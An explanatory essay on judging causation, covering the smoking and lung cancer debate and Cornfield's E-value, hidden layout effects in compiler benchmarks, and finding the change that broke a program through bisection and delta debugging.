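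Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer. They rejected reverse causation because smoking had always begun before the symptoms. They also couldn't think of a common cause that would make people smoke and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later.

### Following doctors and other men

In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to about 60,000 British doctors to ask about their smoking, and some 40,000 replied. This was a cohort study, which records the exposure first and then tracks who falls ill. A diagnosis therefore couldn't distort anyone's memory of how much they had smoked, and the researchers didn't have to choose a comparison group from hospital wards. The first results, in June 1954, confirmed the link with lung cancer. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) covers 34,439 of the men, followed until 2001.

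An American cohort study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 men for 44 months and found 10.7 times as many lung cancer deaths among smokers as among non-smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined ratio of 10.8 for the seven cohort studies available by 1964, whose individual ratios ranged from 4.9 to 20.2.

### Fisher's objections

Fisher was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but doesn't show that they were wrong. According to *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), the historian Robert Proctor thinks Fisher was naive rather than dishonest, unlike cigarette executives, who had plenty of evidence that their product caused cancer.

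Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, accepted that smoking and lung cancer were associated and that a randomised trial was impossible. But he argued that without random assignment, the association could have explanations other than smoking causing cancer, and that repeating the same kind of study 19 times did nothing to exclude them. Studies of hormone therapy later showed that he was right about repetition.

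Early cancer might make people smoke. A pre-cancerous condition exists for years before any symptoms and involves slight chronic inflammation. People often light a cigarette when something irritates them, so they might smoke to soothe an irritation they don't consciously notice. Doll and Hill's reply about the order of events doesn't rule this out, because they could date only the symptoms, not the start of the pre-cancerous condition.

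Fisher thought a common cause was more likely, most obviously a person's genes. Inbred strains of mice almost always differ in how often they get cancer. If genes also influence who takes up smoking, smokers and non-smokers would have different cancer rates even if tobacco were harmless.

Fisher looked for evidence of this in twins and published his findings in two letters in 1958. Among 51 pairs of identical male twins in Germany, 12 pairs (24%) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (52%). A writer in *New Scientist* suggested that identical twins copy each other more. Fisher then obtained British data on 53 pairs of identical female twins. Habits differed in 4 of the 27 pairs separated around birth and in 5 of the 26 pairs raised together, so copying did not seem to be the explanation.

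Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, also denied that two popular arguments strengthened the case that smoking causes cancer. The first was that heavy smokers got more cancer than light smokers, and the second was that people who had given up got less than those who continued. Fisher argued that if genes explained why smokers get more cancer, they could also explain why the keenest smokers get the most, and why people who find it easy to stop get less.

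His most awkward evidence came from Doll and Hill's own questionnaire. If smoke causes cancer by touching the lungs, people who inhale should be at greater risk. In the 1950 study, 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the other smokers. Fisher obtained the original counts, which allowed him to compare men who had smoked similar amounts:

| Most cigarettes ever smoked per day | Inhalers among men with lung cancer | Inhalers among other men |
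|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 7 of 24 (29%) | 17 of 38 (45%) |
| 5–14 | 141 of 208 (68%) | 162 of 242 (67%) |
| 15–24 | 133 of 196 (68%) | 157 of 201 (78%) |
| 25–49 | 96 of 174 (55%) | 74 of 118 (63%) |
| 50 or more | 21 of 45 (47%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

Inhaling was less common among the cancer patients in four of the five groups, and the overall difference was significant at about the 1% level. Fisher asked why the researchers didn't recommend inhaling to prevent cancer, if an association was enough to condemn cigarettes. He was also annoyed that they had left out the question about inhaling when they wrote to the doctors, who would certainly have understood it.

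### How common would a hidden cause have to be?

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues published a reply to critics of the smoking studies. They couldn't rule out a hidden cause, so they calculated how strong one would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden factor X, such as a gene, produces the whole association. A share $p_1$ of smokers and a smaller share $p_0$ of non-smokers have X. It multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by k, whether or not they smoke. The ratio of the smokers' average risk to the non-smokers' is then

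$$RR=\frac{1+p_1(k-1)}{1+p_0(k-1)}$$

This ratio can never exceed $p_1/p_0$. To check, write the claim as $p_1/p_0 \ge RR$ and multiply out both denominators:

$$p_1+p_1p_0(k-1)\;\ge\;p_0+p_1p_0(k-1)$$

The last terms cancel, leaving $p_1 \ge p_0$, which we assumed at the start. So if smokers have nine times the risk, X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. X must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold, because the top of the fraction is at most k and the bottom is at least 1.

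No more than 100% of smokers can have X, so at most one non-smoker in nine can have it. The limit is much lower when non-smokers are compared with heavy smokers. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) gives heavy smokers' risk in the 1959 paper as about 60 times that of non-smokers. A gene that explained this would have to be 60 times as common among heavy smokers, so at most 2% of non-smokers could have it.

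Anyone could still suggest an unknown factor, but they now had to claim that it was stronger than almost anything known to affect either smoking or cancer. The 1959 paper's summary, which Milo Schield reprints in a collection of material about Cornfield, states that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

### The E-value

Cornfield's two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If half of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have a gene that raises the risk tenfold, the gene meets both conditions, but the formula gives a ratio of only 3.8.

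To find the most that a hidden factor could explain, let a be $p_1/p_0$, the number of times more common X is among smokers. For given values of a and k, the ratio is greatest when every smoker has X, so $p_1$ is 1 and $p_0$ is 1/a. Substituting these values gives

$$RR_{\max}=\frac{a\,k}{a+k-1}$$

With a and k both equal to 10, the maximum is 5.3. If the two strengths are equal, we can set both to E and solve $E^2/(2E-1)=RR$, which gives

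$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

For a ratio of 9, E is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. A hidden factor could explain away the whole association if it were 17.5 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 17.5. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other. If it were only ten times as common among smokers, it would have to multiply the risk by 81.

In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, Ding and VanderWeele (2015) proved that the same limit holds for any number of hidden factors of any kind, including factors that are more dangerous in smokers. They later named E the E-value. For an exposure that seems protective, researchers invert the ratio before using the formula.

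The E-value doesn't give the probability that a strong enough confounder exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating that probability, but a researcher must first specify how likely confounders of various strengths are. The E-value also covers only confounding. The relative risk of 0.64 for heart disease among nurses taking hormones has an E-value of 2.5, yet most of the supposed benefit disappeared when researchers changed the comparison, without finding any new confounder.

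An association with a low E-value can still be causal. In Hammond and Horn's study, smokers died from coronary disease at 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, which gives an E-value of 2.8. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) reports that Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, had found bad temper to be 2.6 times as common among smokers. The formula shows that bad temper could account for the link if it tripled the risk of dying from heart disease, which was not absurd. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee accepted that smoking causes lung cancer but left the question open for coronary disease. Smoking does cause coronary disease, but researchers needed more evidence than the size of the ratio to establish this.

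The same calculation applies to Fisher's taunt about inhaling. The figures of 61.6% and 67.2% give an odds ratio of 0.78, with an E-value of only about 1.9. Many ordinary differences between people who inhale and people who don't could produce an association that weak. So one can consistently believe that cigarettes cause cancer and doubt that inhaling prevents it.

### Testing early disease and genes

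Fisher's idea that early cancer prompts smoking is hard to reconcile with how long many patients had smoked. He wrote of lung cancer approaching over 15 years, but 302 of Doll and Hill's 688 smokers with lung cancer had smoked for at least 40 years. An irritated lung might lead a smoker to smoke more, but it can't explain why so few men who had never smoked got the disease.

Cohort studies could also test whether early disease made people smoke. If it did, the association should be strongest for deaths soon after the questionnaire and then fade. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, had objected that the way people entered these studies made the non-smokers unusually healthy at the start, which would have produced the same pattern. Zwahlen quotes Cornfield and colleagues' reply that the association was stronger later in the follow-up than earlier.

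The genetic explanation is harder to dismiss, because genes come before both smoking and cancer. Fisher was right that a dose-response relationship doesn't exclude it. But that relationship does make his explanation less plausible, since the gene would have to be rarer still among non-smokers to account for the risk of heavy smokers.

Evidence from people who quit smoking is also imperfect, because they choose to quit. The long follow-up of the British doctors made it more informative. Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) reports that stopping at age 60, 50, 40 or 30 gained about 3, 6, 9 or 10 years of life expectancy, respectively. These figures cover all causes of death. To explain them by genes alone, one would have to suppose that people with healthier genes both quit more often and quit earlier.

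Genes can't explain the rise in lung cancer either, since they don't change much in 25 years. Fisher conceded this but argued that smoking couldn't explain the rise, because lung cancer was increasing faster in men while smoking was increasing faster in women. Doll and Hill had already noted in 1950 that most women old enough to get cancer had never smoked or had started only recently. If the disease takes decades to develop, the rise in women's lung cancer should lag behind the rise in their smoking.

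Fisher's twin data suggest that genes influence smoking, which is half of his theory, but they include no information about cancer. A better test is to compare identical twins of whom only one smokes. If genes explained the whole association, both twins should be equally likely to get lung cancer. The Nordic Twin Study of Cancer made this comparison in 2017 and found that twins who had smoked got lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of their co-twins who never had (confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). The interval is wide because such pairs are uncommon and lung cancer is rare, but it excludes the equal rates expected under Fisher's theory.

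In 2008, three teams searching the whole genome found gene variants close to what Fisher had imagined. The variants, in a group of nicotine receptor genes on chromosome 15, are more common in people with lung cancer, and smokers who carry them tend to smoke more. But each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%. The variants also cannot be nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers, as Cornfield's condition requires, because many more than one in nine non-smokers carry them. And because they increase smoking, at least part of their effect on cancer probably comes from tobacco. Researchers now use such variants to study the effects of smoking, a method called Mendelian randomisation.

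The inhaling result never had such a clear explanation in the original data. When Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all their other patients, allowing for age and sex, the difference in inhaling shrank to a size that chance could easily produce. They thought the effect of inhaling might depend on where in the lungs smoke particles settle, which nobody yet knew. Fisher's table was a good argument against a simple theory of how smoke reaches the tissue, but a much weaker argument that smoking doesn't cause cancer.

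### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's co-author, gave a lecture on how to decide whether an association is causal. He listed nine things to consider, and the table shows the evidence on smoking for each.

| Consideration | Question | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | About ninefold or more |
| Consistency | Do different studies find it? | Significant in 23 of the 25 case-control studies available by 1964 |
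| Specificity | Is the exposure linked mainly to one disease? | It seemed so in 1950, but not later |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Many patients had smoked for over 40 years |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Yes |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | In 1950, arsenic was the only carcinogen known in smoke |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known? | Men took up smoking before women and got more lung cancer |
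| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the disease? | Quitters had lower risk, but animal results were inconsistent |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Nickel refiners also had high rates of cancer |

Specificity shows why this can't be a scoring system. In 1950 Doll and Hill found no link between smoking and other respiratory diseases or other cancers, and took this as a sign that the association was specific to lung cancer. An international agency later believed smoking could cause 13 types of cancer in men, and after 50 years the study of doctors had linked it to 11 of them. The case against smoking had grown stronger even though the association had become much less specific.

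Epidemiologists such as Kenneth Rothman have argued that only temporality is necessary, because an effect can't precede its cause. A cause can be weak, act by an unknown mechanism, or have no effect below some dose. A confounder can also produce a strong, consistent association that rises with dose, as Fisher had pointed out.

Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints on causation could be required or could settle the matter alone. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes his warning that they were not "hard and fast rules of evidence that must be obeyed". Many textbooks turned them into a checklist anyway. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* argues that the checklist gives no method for deciding when to tick a box or what to conclude from the ticks.

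### "Correlation is not causation"

Fisher warned in 1958 that correlation is not causation, and illustrated this with Yule's example that Britain had more divorces in years when it imported more apples. The warning was correct, but it applies to every observational study, so it isn't enough by itself to distinguish the link between smoking and lung cancer from the link between apple imports and divorces.

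Fisher's argument was useful to anyone who wanted the question to stay open. In June 1959, The Spectator (1959) recommended his pamphlet and said there was "no evidence" that smoking causes lung cancer, and that lung cancer might just as well cause smoking. Fisher himself had thought the reverse explanation the less likely of his two. Around 1960, Clarence Little, the scientific director of the American tobacco industry's research committee, wrote in *A Brief Review* that the whole case against tobacco rested on a "statistical association", an objection that did not require him to propose another cause of the cancers.

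A fair objection names an alternative and a result that would count against it, and much of what Fisher wrote met that standard. He proposed feasible studies of inhaling and of genes, and he collected twin data himself. But he demanded less evidence for his own hypothesis than for the other side's. He wanted near-certainty before anyone warned the public, yet he was content to call the genetic differences between smokers and non-smokers "not a very long shot". According to Schield, he never replied to Cornfield's calculation of how common a gene would have to be for his hypothesis to hold.

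An objection becomes a way of stalling when no obtainable evidence could satisfy it, or when the person making it ignores the evidence they asked for. Examples include asking for a randomised trial of smoking, and repeating that an unknown factor might explain the link with lung cancer after Cornfield had shown how extreme that factor would have to be.

In *The Case Against the Cigarette*, Lilienfeld defined a cause as a factor whose removal would make a disease less frequent, which is the definition a health minister needs. Fisher accepted that a smoker could sensibly quit as insurance against an uncertain danger, but he opposed a publicly funded campaign to frighten people before the science was certain. Saying nothing also did harm, though. According to later figures from the British doctors, a smoker who put off quitting from age 50 to 60 lost about three years of life expectancy.

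## Compiler benchmarks: hidden influences in a controlled experiment

Unlike the smoking researchers, programmers who want to know whether a change makes software faster can set the supposed cause themselves and repeat the experiment as often as they like. For example, they can test the optimisation settings of a compiler, which translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. At higher settings, the compiler does more work to produce fast instructions. The two highest numbered settings in gcc, a widely used compiler, are O2 and O3. O3 does everything O2 does and adds further optimisations.

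To find out whether the additions help, a researcher compiles a program at both settings, runs each version several times on the same machine with the same input, and divides the O2 time by the O3 time. A ratio above 1 means that O3 is faster. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) found in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* that details nobody would think to report could turn a gain from O3 into a loss, even when only the setting seemed to change. They called this **measurement bias**, meaning that the experimental setup favours one of the two systems.

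### Link order and environment size

Mytkowicz and colleagues tested the 12 C programs in SPEC CPU2006, a standard collection of benchmarks. They used idle machines and local disks and repeated every measurement. Then they varied two details that don't affect what a program computes.

One detail was the link order, which is the order in which a tool called a linker joins the separately compiled files of a large program. The researchers tried the default order, alphabetical order and 31 random orders. The other was the size of the environment variables, pieces of text, such as the user's name, that the operating system passes to every program. The researchers lengthened a variable that the programs never used, 63 bytes at a time, up to about 4,000 bytes.

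| What varied | Program | Processor | Lowest O2/O3 ratio | Highest O2/O3 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link order | perlbench | Core 2 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Link order | bzip2 | Simulated | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Environment size | perlbench | Core 2 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Environment size | lbm | Core 2 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

Elsewhere the paper gives perlbench's range for link order as a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup. On the Core 2, link order determined whether O3 sped up or slowed down five of the 12 programs, and environment size did so for four. Most programs changed less than those in the table. The median gap between a program's highest and lowest ratios was 0.02 for link order and 0.01 for environment size. On the older Pentium 4, the medians were higher, at 0.08 and 0.04. Intel's own compiler, which the researchers had expected to suit Intel's processors better, showed the bias too.

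Mytkowicz and colleagues also looked at 88 papers with experimental evaluations from four leading conferences. None mentioned link order or environment size, and the median speedup they reported was 10%. A bias of several percentage points could account for much of a gain that size, though this doesn't show that any particular paper was wrong. Using several benchmark programs, as most of the papers did, may not cancel out the bias. When the team averaged the O3 speedup over all 12 of its own programs, the average still varied by 7% across 66 setups.

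### How memory layout affects speed

Both details change where a program's code and data sit in memory. A processor fetches memory in fixed-size blocks, and a short loop may fit inside one block or straddle two, depending on where it starts. In the simulated processor, a frequently used loop in bzip2 ran faster when it fitted in a single block, which explained the results for that program. The researchers suspected the same of the Core 2, but Intel had published too little about the chip for them to confirm it.

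Environment variables can affect a program's running time because the operating system loads them into memory before the stack, the area where the program keeps its local variables. A longer environment therefore shifts the whole stack. In a tiny test program that only added 1 to three variables in a loop, these shifts often changed the running time by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

To test this explanation, Mytkowicz and colleagues forced the stack to start at the same address regardless of environment size. If environment size affects speed only by moving the stack, this should remove the effect, and it did for every program except perlbench. Perlbench copies the environment variables into another area of memory, the heap, which shifts the data there too. When the researchers fixed the start of the heap instead, the effect on perlbench became much smaller, and they attributed the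 rest to the stack.

The researchers had less success finding out what happened inside the processor. They counted 340 kinds of hardware event in perlbench's fastest and slowest environments. The count of how often the processor had to delay reading from memory, for example because of an earlier write, was ten times as high in one environment as in the other. That is a plausible cause of the slowdown, but with 340 counts, a difference in one of them is only a correlation. They couldn't determine from the processor which variables were responsible, so they called this cause probable.

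### Why repeating a run doesn't help

Switching from O2 to O3 changes the size of many functions, which moves the code that follows them. The comparison therefore changes the layout as well as the instructions. Suppose that a program has only two possible layouts, and that O3 saves two seconds in both:

| Setting | Good layout | Bad layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| O2 | 100 s | 108 s | 104 s |
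| O3 | 98 s | 106 s | 102 s |

On one researcher's computer, the O2 version happens to get the good layout and the O3 version the bad one. She measures 100 seconds for O2 and 106 for O3, and concludes that O3 makes the program six seconds slower. A colleague with a longer username gets the opposite layouts, measures 108 seconds for O2 and 98 for O3, and concludes that O3 makes it ten seconds faster.

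Suppose also that the time varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one second. With five runs of each version, the first researcher's 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.2 seconds either side of her six-second loss. With 500 runs of each, it extends only 0.12 seconds. The extra runs only make her more certain of the wrong answer, because every run uses the same two layouts.

If a coin toss chose the layout for each run instead, the times would vary more, with a standard deviation of about 4.1 seconds. Five runs of each version would then give an interval of about five seconds either side, which is too wide to be useful. With 500 runs of each, the interval would narrow to half a second either side of the correct answer, which is a gain of two seconds. The coin toss breaks the link between setting and layout, just as random assignment breaks the link between treatment and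 patient in a medical trial.

More generally, suppose a researcher tests each setting in m randomly chosen layouts, with n runs in each. If layouts differ with standard deviation $\sigma_L$ and runs within a layout with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the variance of the estimated difference between the settings is

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_L^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{mn}\right)$$

Repeating runs increases n, which reduces only the second term. In the example, $\sigma_L$ is 4 and $\sigma_R$ is 1. One layout with 500 runs gives a typical error of 5.7 seconds, while 500 layouts with one run each give 0.26 seconds.

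Poirier, Rohou and Serrano (2025), in *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers*, ran into this problem on recent processors. They had added code to programs so that the programs could optimise themselves while running, and they first measured the effect of adding the code without running it. One program became 5.28% faster and another 5.17% slower, with p-values of about $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-114}$. Those p-values correctly show that the two versions of each program differed in speed, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that the added code was doing something useful.

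Mytkowicz and colleagues randomised the setup for perlbench by combining 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, and ran each of the 484 combinations three times. O3 made the program 0.7% faster on average, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. That margin is probably too small, because the 484 setups share only 22 link orders and aren't independent. Even so, the average is far from the extremes in the first table, where results from single setups ranged from a 9% loss to a 10% gain.

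### Randomising during the run

Changing the link order moves whole files but leaves the functions within each file in the same order. In *STABILIZER* (2013), Curtsinger and Berger describe a tool that repeatedly moves individual functions while the program runs.

Every half second, Stabilizer puts a trap at the start of each function. When the program next calls that function, the trap hands control to Stabilizer, which copies the function to a random address and lets the program continue from there. Stabilizer also inserts random gaps of up to 4,096 bytes between the blocks of local variables on the stack and picks random addresses for new data on the heap. A one-minute run therefore samples about 120 layouts, so fast and slow ones tend to average out. Total run times usually follow a bell curve, which lets researchers use standard statistical tests.

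Curtsinger and Berger used it to compare two optimisation settings, O2 and O3, of another compiler, LLVM, on 18 programs. The speed differed significantly between the settings in nine programs, and O3 was slower in three of those. A test across all 18 programs gave a p-value of 0.264, and they concluded that the effect of O3 was "indistinguishable from random noise".

That conclusion is too strong for individual programs. If O3 made no difference to any of them, about one of the 18 tests should have been significant by chance, not nine. It seems more likely that O3 helped some programs and harmed others, with an average benefit too small for the overall test to detect. The overall test wasn't very sensitive. It gave a p-value of 0.09 for O2 against O1, the setting below it, even though 17 of the 18 programs differed significantly. The results come from one old version of LLVM, so they don't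 show whether O3 is worth using today.

### Benchmarking since 2009

LLVM's *Add --shuffle-sections=seed to shuffle input sections* (2020) added a linker option that randomises benchmarks by shuffling input sections, and credited the idea to the 2009 paper. In a later request for comments on the LLVM forum, Google objected that shuffling separates functions that normally sit close together, which can slow a program down in a way that no real release would. Google proposed inserting small random gaps instead, before about one section of code in 16, as if later edits had made some functions slightly longer. Collingbourne's *ELF* (2024) added such an option to the linker. LLVM's *Add lld benchmarking script* combines this option with random environment sizes, and alternates between the old and new versions of the linker so that any gradual change in the machine affects both.

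*Is Big Data Performance Reproducible in Modern Cloud Networks?* (2019) surveyed articles on cloud computing and found that over 60% left out basic information, such as how many times the researchers had repeated an experiment or whether a figure was a mean or a median. Most of the articles that gave the number of repetitions reported only three, five or ten.

Researchers who cite the 2009 paper respond to it differently. *Throughput per Megabyte* (2026), a comparison of programming languages, fixed the processor's clock speed, switched off background services and rebooted between languages. This reduces noise but preserves any advantage that the fixed setup gives to one program. *Measuring Tabular Data Formats Cold* (2026) randomised the order of its runs over several sessions. This protects against gradual changes in the machine but doesn't by itself change how each program's code is laid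 out.

Many software projects don't measure speed before accepting a change. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes that AI coding agents had proposed to fix performance problems in public projects. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. When the researchers re-ran 30 of the accepted changes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, three delivered less, and nine had no significant benefit or made the program slower. These failures may have had little to do with memory layout.

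### Costs and limits of randomising

Stabilizer slowed programs by a median of 6.7%, and four of the 18 by more than 30%. Both versions in a comparison run under the tool, so the slowdown doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it makes the many runs that randomising requires take longer. Stabilizer also can't move heap data that a program is already using. Berger wrote in the discussion of Google's proposal that nobody can use the code directly today because it relies on such an old version of LLVM.

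It also didn't suit Poirier and colleagues, whose optimisation rewrites a program's instructions while the program runs. Instead, they built a single version of each program and switched the optimisation on or off with an environment variable that was always one character long, so the code layout was the same in both conditions. The optimisation removed some memory reads, as intended, but the programs ran 0.03% slower on average. They could hold the layout fixed because the same program could run with or without the optimisation, which isn't possible when comparing O2 with O3.

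A step that looks random may not be random. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) considers requesting a new block of memory before each measurement, which should vary the data's position. But the system reused the same addresses in an almost regular pattern.

Randomising the layout does not control for other influences that carry over between runs, such as processor temperature. Melis (2026) argues in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* that nobody can measure a program's true average running time without unrealistic assumptions about such influences. He recommends estimating only the difference between programs within one experiment, using randomisation and blocking (grouping runs so that each program faces similar conditions). If a hot room slows both programs by the same amount, the estimated difference is still correct.

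These precautions matter most when the measured difference is small. In *How to benchmark*, Scherer (2026) says he checks his email while his benchmarks run. He thinks researchers' own mistakes, such as forgetting to switch on a competitor's optimisations, usually matter more than noise from the machine. A bias of a few per cent won't reverse a twofold speedup, but a wrong build setting might. To catch such mistakes, he suggests testing the explanation for a speedup as well as measuring it. If program A seems to beat program B because of one function, researchers can give A a slower version of that function, modelled on B's, and check whether A's lead disappears.

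## Finding the change that broke a program: GDB, Mozilla and delta debugging

When a program stops working, its programmers want to know which change is responsible. They can undo a change, run the program again and see whether it still fails. The result is usually a yes or no, which is easier to interpret than a difference of a few per cent between two compiler settings. But there may be thousands of changes to try, and the change that triggers a failure isn't always the one that contains the mistake.

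### Debugging as a series of experiments

The computer scientist Andreas Zeller describes debugging as a form of the scientific method in *Scientific Debugging*, a chapter of his 2005 textbook *Why Programs Fail*. The programmer observes a failure, thinks of a hypothesis that would explain it, predicts what else should be true if the hypothesis is right, and checks. If the prediction holds, the programmer makes the hypothesis more specific and tests it again. If not, the programmer needs another hypothesis.

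Zeller's example is a program that should sort numbers. Someone enters 11 and 14, and it prints 0 and 11. He first guesses that the sorting routine spoils a correct list. If so, the list should contain only 11 and 14 when the routine starts. He pauses the program at that point and finds three entries, 11, 14 and 0, so the guess is wrong. He next guesses that the program fails because the routine receives the wrong length, 3 instead of 2. He pauses the program again, changes the 3 to a 2 and resumes it, and it prints 11 and 14. The wrong length comes from an earlier line that counts the program's own name as one of the entries. Correcting that line fixes the output.

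Seeing that the length was 3 instead of 2 showed only that it might have caused the failure. Setting it to 2 was an intervention, and it showed that the length was the cause. Zeller advises programmers who haven't found a fault after ten minutes of informal guessing to write down every hypothesis, prediction and result, so they don't have to remember which explanations they have already ruled out.

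Medical trials compare groups because a doctor can see only one of a patient's two potential outcomes, with the drug or without it. A programmer can often see both outcomes by running a program twice from the same starting point, with one change in the second run. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the programmer doesn't need randomisation to balance other factors.

Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, overstates the case when he concludes that debugging is "the only scientific discipline which can claim dealing with actual causality". He assumes that the same starting point always leads to the same result, but some programs, such as Npgsql and Kafka in the next section, fail in one run and work in another. An edit can also alter more than the programmer intends, as in the compiler benchmarks, where changing the code also moved it in memory. When a failure repeats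 reliably, though, a programmer can make a better comparison between runs than any a doctor can make on one patient.

If a cause is anything without which the program wouldn't have failed, every failure has too many causes, including the electricity being on and someone having written the program. Zeller therefore looks for the smallest difference between a run that fails and a run that doesn't.

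### Does it help to suggest a hypothesis?

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020), Alaboudi and LaToza asked 20 developers, all graduate students with a median of two years' industry experience, to repair three short web programs taken from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Each developer worked on one program without help, one with two suggestions about which lines might be faulty, and one with two suggested hypotheses about the cause. In each pair, the first suggestion was wrong and the second was right. Some of the repair attempts failed.

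| Help | Repaired the program |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Fault locations | 13 of 20 |
| Hypotheses | 16 of 20 |

With the hypotheses, 80% of developers succeeded, compared with 55% without help. Alaboudi and LaToza report that the hypotheses made developers "six times more likely" to succeed, but the six is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates. It is adjusted for the task and for the developer's experience and knowledge (p = 0.04). For fault locations, the odds ratio was 1.4, which chance could easily produce.

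The study is reasonable evidence that a good hypothesis helps, but weaker evidence that hypotheses help more than fault locations, since the difference between 16 and 13 successes out of 20 could be chance. The programs were only 36 to 45 lines long, so pointing to a line didn't narrow the search much, and Alaboudi and LaToza accept that it might help more in a large program. The hypotheses also came with instructions for testing them, drawn from the Stack Overflow answers, and these instructions sometimes included most of the repair. However, one developer who had looked at the faulty line was "still not sure how to fix the code", which suggests that knowing the location may not be enough.

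Developers who had the right hypothesis before they could edit or run the code had five times the odds of repairing the program. This correlation may not be causal, because good programmers may be better at both guessing causes and writing repairs. Adjusting for years of experience and scores on a nine-question quiz is unlikely to account for all of the difference in skill. The comparison between kinds of help doesn't have this problem, because the kind of help each developer got on each program was random.

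Without help, the developers came up with a median of two hypotheses per fault, and only 15 of their 38 hypotheses were correct.

### Bisection

A programmer can sometimes find the change that broke a program with hardly any hypothesis about the cause. Most software projects store every change in order, so if last month's version worked and today's doesn't, the programmer can test the version halfway between them. If that version works, the faulty change came later; otherwise, it is in the earlier half. Repeating this halves the number of candidates each time, so searching $n$ changes takes about $\log_2 n$ tests, or ten for 1,000 changes and 20 for a million. The manual for Git, the most widely used system for storing such histories, has an example with 675 versions left to test and an estimate of roughly ten steps.

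This method, called **bisection**, assumes that the program switched from working to failing only once. Suppose that change 200 broke it, change 400 repaired it and change 700 broke it again. The version after change 500 works, so the search moves on to later changes and ends at 700, missing change 200. Change 700 did break the program, so the answer is correct but incomplete. Bisection always keeps a working version at one end of its range and a failing version at the other, so it must end at two neighbouring versions of which one works and the other fails, though there may be other such pairs.

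An unreliable test is a more serious problem, because one wrong result makes the search discard the half that contains the culprit. Suppose a test wrongly fails 10% of the time on working versions, and the culprit is equally likely to be any of the changes. About half of the versions tested will be working ones, so each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. A search of ten steps then ends at the wrong change 40% of the time, since $1-0.95^{10}$ is 0.40.

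Even with a perfect test, bisection identifies only one change. If two changes together cause a failure, it finds the later one but does not show that the earlier one is also needed.

### Delta debugging

*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a failure Zeller met while using GDB, a debugger that lets programmers pause a running program and inspect it. He had helped write DDD, a graphical front end for GDB. When he upgraded GDB from release 4.16 to 4.17, the arguments he entered in DDD no longer reached the program he was debugging. He had both releases, but he couldn't bisect the changes between them because he had no record of the order in which GDB's developers had made them.

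His method, **delta debugging**, treats the differences between the two releases as changes that can be applied in any combination. It tracks which changes are suspects and which stay applied during the current search. At first, all are suspects and none stay applied.

1. If only one suspect is left, report it.
2. Otherwise, split the suspects into two halves, A and B.
3. Test the program with A and the changes that stay applied. If it fails, return to step 1 with only A as suspects.
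4. If it works, do the same test with B in place of A. If the program fails, return to step 1 with only B as suspects.
5. If it works both times, the failure needs something from each half. Search A while B stays applied, then search B while A stays applied, and report everything that turns up.

Suppose there are eight changes, and the program fails only if changes 3 and 6 are both present:

| Test | Changes applied | Program | What follows |
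|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Works | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Works | The failure needs both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 + 5, 6, 7, 8 | Works | |
| 4 | 3, 4 + 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | Search 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 3 + 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fails | Change 3 is needed |
| 6 | 5, 6 + 1, 2, 3, 4 | Fails | Search 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 5 + 1, 2, 3, 4 | Works | |
| 8 | 6 + 1, 2, 3, 4 | Fails | Change 6 is needed |

Zeller's version of this example stops after test 7, when the failure might still require change 5 as well as change 6. His algorithm, as he defines it, runs the eighth test. Eight tests is far fewer than the 256 possible combinations. An ordinary bisection, applying the changes in order, would have found change 6 in three tests but missed change 3. If the failure had required all eight changes, delta debugging would have taken 14 tests.

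The algorithm returns a set with no unnecessary changes if three conditions hold. Adding changes to a failing combination must never make the program work again. There must not be two separate sets of changes that can each cause the failure. And every combination must produce a program that the programmer can build and test. If there are two separate sets, the algorithm finds one of them, and the programmer can undo those changes and search again.

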